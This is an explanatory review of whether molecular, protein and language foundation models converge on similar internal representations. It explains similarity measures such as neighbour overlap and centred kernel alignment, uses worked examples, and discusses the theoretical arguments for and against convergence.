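# Convergence of representations across molecular, protein and language foundation models

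## Models trained on matter and the claim that they converge

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to arrange the same inputs in increasingly similar ways as the networks improve. The idea developed from work on models of images and text, and researchers have more recently tested it on models of matter (molecules, crystals and proteins). Before such a model predicts anything about a molecule, it turns the molecule into a list of numbers, called its representation or embedding. The numbers act as coordinates, so a list of 768 numbers, for example, places the molecule at a point in a 768-dimensional space, usually near molecules that resemble it.

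*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models from five families. Four of the families are scientific foundation models, which researchers train on large scientific datasets and then reuse for many tasks. The fifth is general language models, which have no special scientific training.

| Family | Input | What the model learns to predict | Examples |
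| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String-based chemistry models | A molecule written as a line of text | Hidden or next characters in the line | MoLFormer, ChemBERTa, ChemGPT |
| Interatomic potentials | Types and 3D positions of atoms | Energy, and the force on each atom | MACE-OFF, UMA, Orb V3 |
| Protein sequence models | A string of amino acid letters | Missing or next amino acids | ESM-2, ESMC |
| Protein structure models | The 3D backbone of a protein | A sequence that folds into that backbone | ProteinMPNN, ESM-IF1 |
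| General language models | Any text | The next word or word fragment | Qwen3, GPT OSS, DeepSeek R1 |

### From ethanol to a vector

SMILES, the usual way of writing a molecule as text, lists atoms by following the bonds from a starting atom. It puts branches in parentheses, marks ring closures with digits, and leaves most hydrogens implicit. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, has two carbon atoms, one oxygen and six hydrogens, and is written as CCO.

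Ross, Belgodere and colleagues (2021), in *Large-Scale Chemical Language Representations Capture Molecular Structure and Properties*, trained MoLFormer on 1.1 billion SMILES strings from the PubChem and ZINC databases. The model learns to predict characters hidden from these strings. If the last character of CCO is hidden, the model assigns a probability to each character that could follow two carbons, such as O for ethanol, N for ethylamine or C for propane. Training doesn't use properties such as boiling point or energy. Ross and colleagues represent a whole molecule by averaging the last hidden layer's vectors for its characters, which gives 768 numbers regardless of the molecule's size.

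The walk along the bonds can start at any atom, so OCC is ethanol too, though software normally picks one standard spelling. In *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) analysed MoLFormer's internal vectors with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Correct but non-standard spellings shifted the representations more than invalid strings did, so the 768 numbers partly record spelling. They also record chemistry, since the same analysis found features in the later layers that respond to atoms in particular substructures, and some that help to predict how a drug behaves in the body.

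An interatomic potential takes the element and position of each atom as input, not a string. For ethanol, that is nine element labels and 27 coordinates. *MACE-OFF* (Kovács, Moore and colleagues, 2023) describes models for organic molecules in which each atom starts with a vector that depends only on its element and has 96 to 192 channels, depending on the size of the model. Two rounds of updates then mix in information about the atoms within 4.5 to 6 ångströms, which covers all of ethanol because the molecule is only about 4 ångströms long. Its two carbons start with identical vectors and end with different ones because only one carbon is next to the oxygen. A readout function converts each atom's vector into a share of the total energy, and the slope of that total with respect to the positions gives the forces.

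The target energies and forces come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation. Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025) scaled this training to about half a billion structures in *UMA*. UMA also takes in charge, spin and a label for which of five DFT set-ups to reproduce. The label is there because the training datasets used different set-ups, whose energies are not directly comparable. To represent a whole molecule or crystal, Edamadaka and colleagues average its atom vectors from just before the readout.

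Edamadaka and colleagues gave molecules to general language models as text, either as a SMILES string ("SMILES: CCO" for ethanol) or as a list of atomic numbers and coordinates. They saved the last layer's hidden states before the models generated any text, so the comparison does not depend on what the models would have written about the molecules.

Ethanol contains no amino acids, so protein models need a different example, such as VQIVYK, a six-residue stretch of the human protein tau. ESM-2 assigns a vector to each of the six letters and updates it using the letters on both sides. According to *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026), the model is trained to predict hidden residues, about 15 per cent of each sequence, which would be roughly one letter in a peptide this short. The training data consist only of sequences, from the UniRef50 database.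 *Deep Learning Model for Amyloidogenicity Prediction using a Pre-trained Protein LLM* (2025) applies the 33-layer version to 1,426 peptides of this length and averages the residue vectors, which gives 1,280 numbers per peptide.

Protein structure models work in the opposite direction. *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas et al., 2022) describes a network trained to take a protein's backbone, without the side chains that would reveal the amino acids, and propose a sequence that folds into it. On natural backbones, ProteinMPNN recovers 52.4 per cent of the original amino acids, compared with 32.9 per cent for Rosetta, an older physics-based program. According to *Ensemble-conditioned protein sequence design with Caliby* (2025), models of this type typically encode the backbone with a graph network before they produce any sequence. The internal vectors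 for the residues can again be averaged into one.

### Why the numbers do not line up

MoLFormer represents ethanol as a vector of 768 numbers, while MACE-OFF uses at most a couple of hundred in each atom's basic channels, so one vector cannot be subtracted from the other. Models within one family have the same problem. The three protein sequence models in *KinForm* (2025) produce vectors of 1,280, 1,152 and 1,024 numbers.

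Even if two models' vectors had the same length, they could not be compared number by number. Shuffling the units in one hidden layer of a trained network, and rearranging the connecting weights to match, reorders the numbers in that layer's vectors but leaves every prediction the same. Training does not fix which unit ends up in which position, so the seventeenth number from one model has no particular relation to the seventeenth number from another. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, point out that plugging one network's layers directly into another fails even when the two differ only by such a shuffle.

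The shuffle does leave something alone, namely how similar ethanol is to methanol inside the network. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, build their definitions on this. A representation is a function f that assigns a vector f(x) to each input x. Its kernel is the table of similarities between all pairs of inputs,

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. Two models that process the same thousand molecules yield two tables of the same size, however long their vectors are, and a score can then compare the tables. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky describes this as "measuring the similarity of similarities". The models can take different kinds of input so long as someone supplies the pairing: CCO for one model,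 the nine atoms with their positions for the other, and so on down the list.

Two models' representations of ethanol can therefore be compared only by where each model places it relative to the other molecules on the list, and a different list can give a different result.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues, then all at MIT, proposed that the internal representations of neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when the networks differ in training objective, data and modality (the form of the data, such as text or images). On this view, a photograph and its caption are two projections of the same underlying world, and a model trained on either kind of projection recovers something of that world. It recovers more as it gets larger and is trained on more data and tasks. *Position: The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, published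 at a machine-learning conference, is a position paper, so it argues for a view and presents evidence for it. Its title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know the objects outside only by their shadows.

For their main new evidence, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to five types of vision model and the images' captions to language models (11, by Quanta Magazine's count). For each image and caption, they listed the ten nearest neighbours of the image in the vision model and of the caption in the language model, then counted the overlap. The overlap increased roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text.

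The scores were low. The highest was 0.16 out of 1, so on average fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) calculates that two unrelated models would score about 0.0098 in this set-up, so 0.16 is about sixteen times chance but still far from a shared representation. It is also a best case, because Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the maximum. They had found only a very weak trend with centred kernel alignment, a score that takes into account all pairs of inputs, not only near neighbours.

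Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that models that solved more of 19 classification tasks were more alike. They wrote that "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way," adapting the opening of *Anna Karenina*. They took the allusion from Bansal and colleagues, who had contrasted an "Anna Karenina scenario," where all successful networks end up with roughly the same internals, with a "snowflakes" scenario, where each is different. The Platonic hypothesis adds that the successful networks share a model of the world.

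The 78-model result, however, makes it hard to separate the effect of a model's competence from the effect of its training data. Sixty of the models were ResNets, an older design, trained by contrastive learning on a range of datasets that included many collections of synthetic images, and the weak models had often been trained on unusual data.

Huh and colleagues acknowledged that their mathematics strictly holds only when each kind of observation preserves everything about the underlying event. Captions do not, and neither do SMILES strings. Ethanol's hydroxyl group can rotate, which gives the molecule two distinct stable shapes with slightly different energies. An interatomic potential gets different coordinates for the two shapes, while a string-based model gets CCO for both. Huh and colleagues suggested that when observations lose information, agreement can rise only to a ceiling set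 by the information the inputs share. In a preliminary test, they found that more detailed captions raised the scores. They also noted that some of the similarity could come from AI developers, who tend to aim for human-like systems and use whatever designs suit the available hardware. They left open whether a score of 0.16 meant strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

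The argument is also limited to systems that have to do well at many tasks, a concession that matters more for chemistry and biology. A special-purpose system might rely on shortcuts, or even on representations "detached from reality", and Huh and colleagues gave protein structure prediction as one example of a narrow task. An interatomic potential is about as narrow, since it only predicts energies and forces. Huh and colleagues expected other modalities to follow the trend they saw in vision and language, but their reasoning does not guarantee this for models like these, so agreement between them needs its own evidence and explanation.

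The 2024 results are now disputed. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the pool of captioned images from 1,024 to 15 million, and the ten-neighbour overlap for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance for so large a pool, but the drop suggests that the original test had picked up mostly coarse categories. They also found that the upward trend levels off with recent language models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making a network deeper or wider can by itself raise similarity scores. After they corrected for this, most of the global convergence disappeared but agreement about near neighbours remained, so they proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis about neighbourhoods alone. In October 2026 Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argued that neighbour overlap is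 mismatched to the Platonic hypothesis, because it tests for one of the least demanding kinds of sameness and the hypothesis requires a very demanding one.

### Agreement, convergence and reality

People on both sides of this dispute often treat three claims as one: that models' representations are similar, that they become more similar as the models improve, and that they are similar because they capture reality.

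Agreement is the easiest criterion to meet. Two models agree if their representations of the same inputs are more similar than chance, even if neither model is good. For example, two models that represented only a molecule's size would agree closely.

A single similarity score cannot establish convergence, because agreement between models has to rise as they get larger, more accurate or more broadly trained. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues distinguished two predictions. "All roads lead to Rome" holds that successful networks learn similar internal representations however they were trained, and "more is better" holds that stronger networks learn better versions of the same representations. They tested both by stitching, which joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a simple trainable layer. Joining image classifiers trained with and without human labels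 raised error by at most about 5 per cent. Lower layers from a network trained on more data improved a weaker network, which a symmetric similarity score could not have shown.

A high similarity score, even a rising one, is weak evidence that models converge because they are learning about reality. As Quanta Magazine points out, stronger models trained on the same data may simply be getting better at picking up the quirks of that data. For example, two interatomic potentials fitted to the same DFT energies will share DFT's errors as well as its successes. Convergence between models trained on different data is better evidence, and convergence between models trained on different types of data is better still.

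MoLFormer learned from strings and MACE-OFF from coordinates and quantum energies, a difference that is useful for testing convergence, but both models trained partly on molecules from PubChem. About 647,000 of the 952,000 structures in the original MACE-OFF training set belong to a subset drawn from PubChem, which is also one of the two databases behind MoLFormer. If the two models place ethanol among similar neighbours, the cause could be the physics of those molecules or chemists' choices about which molecules to synthesise, study and deposit in the database.

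## How the similarity of two models' representations is measured

Researchers can compare two models' vectors for the same molecules in several ways. Some measures use only which molecules are neighbours, others use all the distances between vectors, and a few are based on how well one model's vectors predict the other's. Two models can therefore score high on one measure and low on another.

### Neighbour overlap and centred kernel alignment

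Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN), the score behind the image and caption results above, uses the least information. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k molecules nearest to molecule i in models A and B, the average share in common is

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

A score of 1 means that every molecule has the same k nearest neighbours in both models. The score does not depend on the order of those neighbours, or on rotation, overall scale or any stretching that preserves the order of distances from each molecule.

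Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the whole table of pairwise similarities, K for model A and L for model B. Centring subtracts row and column averages from each table, so that shifting all the vectors together has no effect. With K̃ and L̃ for the centred tables,

CKA = ⟨K̃, L̃⟩ / (‖K̃‖ ‖L̃‖).

The numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the size of each table keeps the result between 0 and 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the tables. Rotating a representation or rescaling all of it equally doesn't change CKA, but doubling the length of a single axis does.

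### Five molecules by hand

Suppose two models place five molecules at these invented distances from one another.

| Model A | Methanol | Ethanol | Ethylamine | Propane | Benzene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methanol | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Ethanol | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Ethylamine | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Propane | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Benzene | 13 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

| Model B | Methanol | Ethanol | Ethylamine | Propane | Benzene |
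| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methanol | 0 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Ethanol | 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Ethylamine | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Propane | 12 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Benzene | 8 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

With k = 2, methanol's nearest neighbours are ethanol and ethylamine in both models, so methanol scores 1. Ethanol also scores 1, because its nearest neighbours are methanol and ethylamine in both. Ethylamine's neighbours are propane and ethanol in model A but ethanol and methanol in model B, so only ethanol is shared and the score is ½. Propane and benzene also score ½, because each has one of its two neighbours in common across the models. The mKNN is the average of the five scores, (1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ½)/5 = 0.7.

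Each table fits five points on a line, so CKA equals the square of the ordinary correlation between the two sets of positions. In the order of the table, the molecules are at 0, 1, 4, 6 and 13 in model A, and at 0, 3, 2, 12 and 8 in model B. Subtracting the averages (4.8 and 5) leaves −4.8, −3.8, −0.8, 1.2 and 8.2 for model A, and −5, −2, −3, 7 and 3 for model B. The products of matching pairs add up to 67, and the squares add up to 106.8 for model A and 96 for model B. CKA is 67²/(106.8 × 96), or 0.44.

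Adding 13 to every distance above 6 in model A's table changes only benzene's four distances, to 26, 25, 22 and 20, as if benzene had moved from 13 to 26 on the line. Those four were already the longest, so the order of all ten distances stays the same. Every molecule keeps its neighbours and mKNN stays at 0.7, but CKA falls to 106²/(455.2 × 96), or 0.26.

A low CKA can therefore come from stretching alone, though this may be uncommon in practice. Shi and colleagues looked for such stretching in 136 pairs of vision and language models. After allowing for a shift and a change of scale, they found that the best order-preserving stretch typically explained about 0.1% or less of the remaining difference in squared distances. The models mostly differed in which inputs were closer together.

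### CKNNA and distance correlation

CKNNA, the main measure in the 59-model study by Edamadaka and colleagues, applies the CKA formula to near neighbours only:

Align(K, L) = Σᵢⱼ α(i, j) K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ

CKNNA = Align(K, L) / √(Align(K, K) · Align(L, L)).

K̄ and L̄ are again centred similarities. The weight α(i, j) is 1 if molecule j is among the k nearest neighbours of molecule i in both tables, and 0 otherwise. Two models get a high score if they share neighbours and also give those neighbours similar values. Rotation and overall scale have no effect, but uneven stretching can change the score because the score also depends on the similarity values. If k covers the whole sample, CKNNA becomes CKA.

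Edamadaka and colleagues mostly used k = 25 neighbours with 50,000 structures. On one dataset of crystals, they tried values of k from 2 to 2,500. The scores rose with k but the ranking of model pairs hardly changed, so they concluded that their results also apply globally. But 2,500 neighbours are only 5 per cent of the sample, so the test is weak evidence about molecules or crystals that lie far apart.

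Distance correlation (dCor) is a better check on that, because it uses every pair. Let pₖₗ be the distance between molecules k and l in model A after subtracting the row and column averages and adding back the overall average, and let qₖₗ be the same quantity in model B. Then

dCor² = Σ pₖₗ qₖₗ / √(Σ pₖₗ² · Σ qₖₗ²).

Edamadaka and colleagues give this ratio as dCor, without taking the square root. The usual coefficient is the square root, which is higher for any value between 0 and 1, so readers need to know which form each study used before comparing figures. Replacing the distances with squared distances turns the ratio into linear CKA. Like CKA, dCor is unaffected by rotation and overall scale but changes under uneven stretching.

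dCor equals 1 only if every distance in one model is the same multiple of the corresponding distance in the other. Edamadaka and colleagues describe a looser condition, saying that a dCor near 1 means one representation is a monotonic function of the other.

### Intrinsic dimension

A model may represent each molecule with 768 numbers yet place them all near a curved surface of five dimensions. Intrinsic dimension, I_d, estimates the dimension of that surface. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) introduced the two-nearest-neighbour estimate, TwoNN, which uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a space of many dimensions, a slightly larger sphere around a point has much more volume, so the second neighbour tends to be only slightly farther away than the first.

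If the points are spread evenly at that scale, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds any given value with probability μ^(−I_d). Writing P(μ) for the share of points whose ratio is at most μ, this gives

I_d = −ln(1 − P(μ)) / ln μ.

To estimate the dimension, researchers sort the observed ratios, plot −ln(1 − P) against ln μ and take the slope of a straight line fitted through the origin, as *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) describes. A quicker estimate uses only the median ratio, where P is ½, and equals ln 2/ln μ. A median ratio of 1.15 gives about 5 dimensions, and 1.07 gives about 10.

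Rotating the representation or changing its overall scale doesn't affect the estimate, but stretching it does. For example, squaring every distance doubles ln μ and halves the estimated dimension without changing which points are neighbours. Noise also affects the estimate, because points scattered slightly around a flat sheet look three-dimensional at very short distances and two-dimensional at longer ones. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces estimators that use more distant neighbours and are less sensitive to noise. Edamadaka and colleagues tried a different estimator with between 5 and 1,000 neighbours, found that the number made little difference, and settled on 50.

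Intrinsic dimension is computed for each model separately, without comparing where two models place the same molecule. Two models that both have an intrinsic dimension of 5 could arrange the same molecules in unrelated ways, so matching dimensions are much weaker evidence of agreement than matching neighbours.

### Measures with a direction

One model may contain everything that another does and more besides. The scores above cannot show this, because swapping the two models leaves them unchanged. Information imbalance, from *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (2021), gives a separate value for each direction:

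Δ(A→B) = (2/n) × the average rank in B of each molecule's nearest neighbour in A.

An information imbalance near 0 means that model A's nearest neighbours are also very close in model B, so A predicts B well. A value near 1 means that they are no closer in B than randomly chosen molecules. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) tested the measure in both directions between random vectors of 100 components and shorter vectors containing only some of those components. The two values differed, as expected. Information imbalance depends only on distance ranks, so rotation, scaling and order-preserving stretching don't affect it.

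For the five molecules above, the nearest neighbours in model A have ranks 2, 2, 4, 3 and 1 in model B, an average of 2.4, so Δ(A→B) is 0.96. Δ(B→A) is 0.88. The lowest possible value with five molecules is 0.4, but both results are close to chance level, even though mKNN was 0.7. The two models have many pairs of neighbours in common, but the closest neighbour often differs between them.

Feature reconstruction errors, from *The role of feature space in atomistic learning* (2020), ask how well one model's vectors predict the other's numbers. Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, apply them to individual atoms. For the global error (GFRE), they fit one linear map P from A's vectors aᵢ to B's vectors bᵢ on a training set, then measure its error on m test atoms:

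GFRE(A→B) = √( Σᵢ ‖bᵢ − P aᵢ‖² / m ).

Chorna and colleagues first centre each model's vectors and scale them to a total variance of 1. An error of 0 then means perfect reconstruction, and guessing the average vector every time gives an error of about 1. The error can exceed 1 when the fit is numerically unstable.

A single linear map can't capture curved relationships. For the local error (LFRE), Chorna and colleagues find each test atom's nearest neighbours in model A, fit a separate linear map to those neighbours, and use it to predict the atom's vector in model B. They combine the errors as before. The local error tends to be lower because a curved relationship is nearly linear over a small enough region.

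Both errors can be low even when the two representations differ in geometry. If model B's representation were a copy of model A's with one axis stretched tenfold, a linear map could reproduce it perfectly, so the global error would be 0. A point's nearest neighbours could still change a great deal, because differences along the stretched axis would dominate the distances.

### What unrelated representations score

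A raw score means little without knowing what two unrelated models would get. For mKNN, they would get k/(n − 1) on average, because each molecule has n − 1 possible neighbours and a molecule on model B's list has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being on model A's list. With k = 25 and n = 50,000, this chance level is about 0.0005, however long the vectors are. For the five molecules, it is 2/4, or 0.5, so the score of 0.7 was only modestly above chance.

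When k is fixed, a larger sample also makes mKNN more demanding, because the nearest neighbours lie closer together. Shi and colleagues compared vision and language models on growing sets of captioned images, with k fixed at 10. Between 256 and 16,384 images, the median score fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the score went from about twice chance to about fourteen times chance. Scores were much steadier when k grew in proportion to the sample.

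CKA has a higher chance level for wider representations. Shi and colleagues give the average over all random pairings as

√(PR_A · PR_B) / (n − 1),

where PR, the participation ratio, is the effective number of directions in which a model's vectors vary. Two unrelated models with 100 effective directions each would score about 0.1 on 1,000 molecules and 0.002 on 50,000. In the hand example each model uses one direction, so chance is ¼, and stretching the table lowered CKA almost exactly to that level.

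Gröger and colleagues put CKA's chance level at roughly the vector width divided by the sample size. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each molecule is similar only to itself. Any two models with this property produce nearly the same table of similarities, even if they have learned unrelated things. Gröger and colleagues also prove that CKA approaches 1 for partly related random representations as the width grows and the sample size stays the same. Other scores built from all pairwise distances have the same problem, which is a reason for caution about dCor on small samples. A debiased version of CKA leaves out each molecule's similarity to itself and averages zero for shuffled pairs. CKNNA behaves more like mKNN because unrelated models share few neighbours.

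### Taking the best pair of layers

Many studies report only the score of the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best score would usually be higher for the 48-layer models even if the models were unrelated. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best would be on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for the 12-layer models and about 3.5 for the 48-layer models.

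Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still favours deeper models. Deeper models also tend to be wider, which raises the chance level of CKA. Edamadaka and colleagues avoid the layer problem by using only one layer from each model.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by estimating the chance level directly from the models under comparison:

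1. Calculate the score for the correctly paired molecules.
2. Keep model A's vectors in order and shuffle model B's, so that ethanol in A might now go with benzene in B. Calculate the score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times. Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles in their tests on random data.
4. Sort all the scores, including the real one, and find the threshold τ that separates the top 5 per cent.
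5. Set the calibrated score to (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or to 0 if the real score is below τ.

Shuffling preserves the distances within each model and removes only the link between the models. The shuffled scores also give a p-value, which is the share of all scores, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real score.

Five molecules allow only 120 pairings, so all of them can be checked. Swapping ethanol and benzene in model B, for example, lowers mKNN from 0.7 to 0.3. Of the 120 pairings, 16 score 0.7 or more, which gives a p-value of 0.13. The observed score of 0.7 is below the threshold of 0.8, so the calibrated score is 0 and the agreement could easily be due to chance.

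If a study reports the best pair of layers, the calibration has to repeat that search. Each shuffle applies the same reordering to all of model B's layers, and the highest score across the layer pairs goes into the sorted list. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best would inflate the score again.

Shi and colleagues object that, for CKA, the pair of layers with the highest chance level tends to set the resulting threshold, and that this can distort or even reverse a trend across model sizes. This problem matters less for mKNN, because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers.

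Simple shuffling also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. A dataset with many slightly distorted copies of the same crystal would break that assumption, and the shuffling would have to take those groups into account. Even a valid test can rule out only the possibility that the two models' representations are completely unrelated.

| Measure | What it compares | What strong agreement does not show |
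| --- | --- | --- |
| mKNN | Which k molecules are nearest to each molecule | That the models agree on distances, or on molecules farther away |
| CKA | All pairwise similarities | That close neighbours match or, for wide vectors and small samples, that the models are related at all |
| CKNNA | Similarities between near neighbours | That the models agree about dissimilar molecules |
| Distance correlation | All pairwise distances | That the models make the same fine distinctions between similar molecules |
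| Intrinsic dimension | The number of dimensions each model's points fill | That the models arrange any of the molecules alike |
| Information imbalance (low means agreement) | How one model ranks the other's nearest neighbours | That prediction works equally well in the other direction |
| Global reconstruction error (low means agreement) | How well one linear map turns A's vectors into B's | That A and B have the same neighbours or distances |
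| Local reconstruction error (low means agreement) | How well separate linear maps do so in each neighbourhood | That one simple rule connects the two spaces |

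## Theoretical reasons to expect convergence, and their limits

Two models can solve the same task with unrelated internal representations, so any similarity between those representations needs an explanation. Theorists have proposed several, but most of their theorems concern idealised models that differ considerably from models of matter.

### Three pressures

Huh and colleagues argue that three pressures make models' representations converge. One is the number of tasks a model has to do well. Every task and training example rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that has to do a thousand tasks well than for one that has to do ten. A single objective can count as many tasks. For example, a model that fills in hidden characters in SMILES strings has to handle both ring closures and charged atoms.

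Increasing model size is another reason to expect convergence. If one representation is best for an objective, small networks may be unable to express it and may learn different substitutes. Larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to be able to express the best representation. This argument assumes that a single best representation exists and that training finds it. For models with different objectives, it also assumes that the objectives have similar optima.

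Larger networks can also fit the same data in more ways, which on its own would make them less alike. Huh and colleagues hypothesise that a bias towards simple solutions counteracts this and gets stronger with network size. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, creates this bias explicitly, and deep networks seem to have it even without weight decay.

The argument that internal representations converge depends most on the simplicity bias, because the other two pressures mainly narrow down what a model computes, and models that compute the same thing can still differ internally. What counts as simple may depend on the architecture. For example, MACE models have rotational symmetry built in, whereas PET-MAD, another interatomic potential, learns it from rotated copies of its training structures.

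### From co-occurrence to a shared kernel

Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of what models might be converging on. Their idealised world is a sequence of discrete events, which each model observes through one modality. The models are contrastive learners, trained to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random.

Suppose a laboratory log lists one solvent after another, and 32 pairs of neighbouring entries have these invented counts:

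| | Methanol | Ethanol | Benzene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methanol | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ethanol | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Benzene | 1 | 1 | 14 |

The derivation has four steps:

1. Compare each count with chance. Methanol and ethanol each make up a quarter of the entries, so random pairing would give 32 × ¼ × ¼ = 2 methanol–ethanol pairs. The log has 3, a ratio of 1.5. For methanol and benzene, the ratio is 1/4.
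2. Turn the ratio into odds. If a share q of the training pairs is genuine, the odds that a pair (a, b) is genuine are q/(1 − q) × P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b)).
3. Take the logarithm. The score that minimises the learner's error is ln[P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))] + c, where c = ln[q/(1 − q)]. The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b.
4. Require the score to be an inner product of two vectors. A learner that reaches the optimum then has ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + c.

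In the example, the PMI is 0.41 for methanol and ethanol and −1.39 for either of them with benzene. Paired with themselves, the two alcohols each have a PMI of 0.69 and benzene has 0.56. No set of vectors has these inner products, but one does exist if 0.5 is added to every value, which corresponds to about 62 per cent genuine pairs. Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists whenever the co-occurrence probabilities are smooth enough.

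The constant cancels out of the distances, so any learner that reaches the optimum puts methanol and ethanol at a squared distance of 0.58 from each other and 4.03 from benzene. The proof depends on the lossless-modality assumption, which is that each event has exactly one string and one set of coordinates, and that no two events share either. Under this assumption, a learner given strings and a learner given coordinates learn from the same table of counts, so they end up with the same kernel.

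Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They computed PMI between colours from pairs of pixels within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and separately took vectors for 20 colour words from two language models. Both roughly reproduced the layout of human colour perception. The comparison was made mostly by eye and covers few items, but it uses real data from two modalities.

The kernel describes the log, not the solvents. If the laboratory had bought less benzene, the counts and the ideal representation would be different, even though the chemistry would be the same.

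### Strings, shapes and surroundings

SMILES strings violate this assumption because both stable shapes of ethanol are written CCO. Suppose the eight ethanol entries in the log are split equally between the two shapes, and two of the three methanol–ethanol pairs involve the first shape. A learner trained on coordinates would estimate a PMI with methanol of 0.69 for the first shape and 0 for the second, whereas one trained on strings would estimate 0.41 for both, and no amount of training could separate them. A test set with only one geometry per molecule would not reveal this loss.

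Neither a protein's sequence nor its structure fully determines the other. A sequence constrains the fold, but the fold also depends on the protein's surroundings. The tau segment VQIVYK, for example, is mostly disordered when tau is free in solution but forms flat strands in the filaments found in Alzheimer's disease. Conversely, many sequences fold into nearly the same backbone.

The training methods don't match the proof's assumptions either. String and protein sequence models learn which characters or residues occur together within one molecule, not which molecules occur near each other. Interatomic potentials don't learn co-occurrence at all. Huh and colleagues cite work suggesting that models trained by prediction also learn co-occurrence relations. That would extend the argument to characters and residues, but it would not show that averaged vectors for whole molecules share a kernel.

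### When equal outputs force similar representations

Identifiability theory asks how far a model's outputs determine its internal vectors. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that choose among labels, such as the next token in a text, with probability

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y)),

where f(x) is the last-layer vector for the input and g(y) is a learned vector for the label. Comparing any label y with a reference label y₀ gives

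ln p(y | x) − ln p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

If a second model assigns the same probabilities, the right-hand side is the same for both models. Each label other than y₀ supplies one linear equation. If the vectors have M components and M of the label differences point in independent directions, solving the equations gives f(x) = A f′(x), with the same matrix A for every input. The two representations therefore differ only by an invertible linear map.

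Language models easily have enough labels to determine every direction in their vectors. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, far more than the number of components in its vectors. ESM-2 has too few labels, because its vectors have 1,280 components but are used to predict only twenty amino acids and a few special symbols. These labels give a few dozen equations at most, which leaves most directions undetermined.

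Interatomic potentials output an energy instead of label probabilities, so the theorem does not apply to them, but the same counting suggests that their features have even more freedom. Chorna and colleagues write that latent features are "only weakly constrained by the learning target". A model could in principle store the energy in one component and fill the rest with unrelated facts about the structure. DFT does not fix how ethanol's total energy is divided among its nine atoms. Chorna and colleagues also compared two models with the same training structures and nearly the same architecture, one trained on energies and forces and the other on the density of electronic states. Neither model's features could fully reconstruct the other's.

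Even when the theorem applies, it does not guarantee shared neighbours, because the matrix A can stretch some directions more than others.

Separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs, and nearly equal outputs guarantee much less than equal ones would. Training on labels reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the data and the model. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence from each other while their representations are far from linearly related. In one construction, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly equivalent representations, stayed at about 0.001 or below. KL divergence gives almost no weight to very unlikely labels, but the theorem relies on those labels to determine the vectors.

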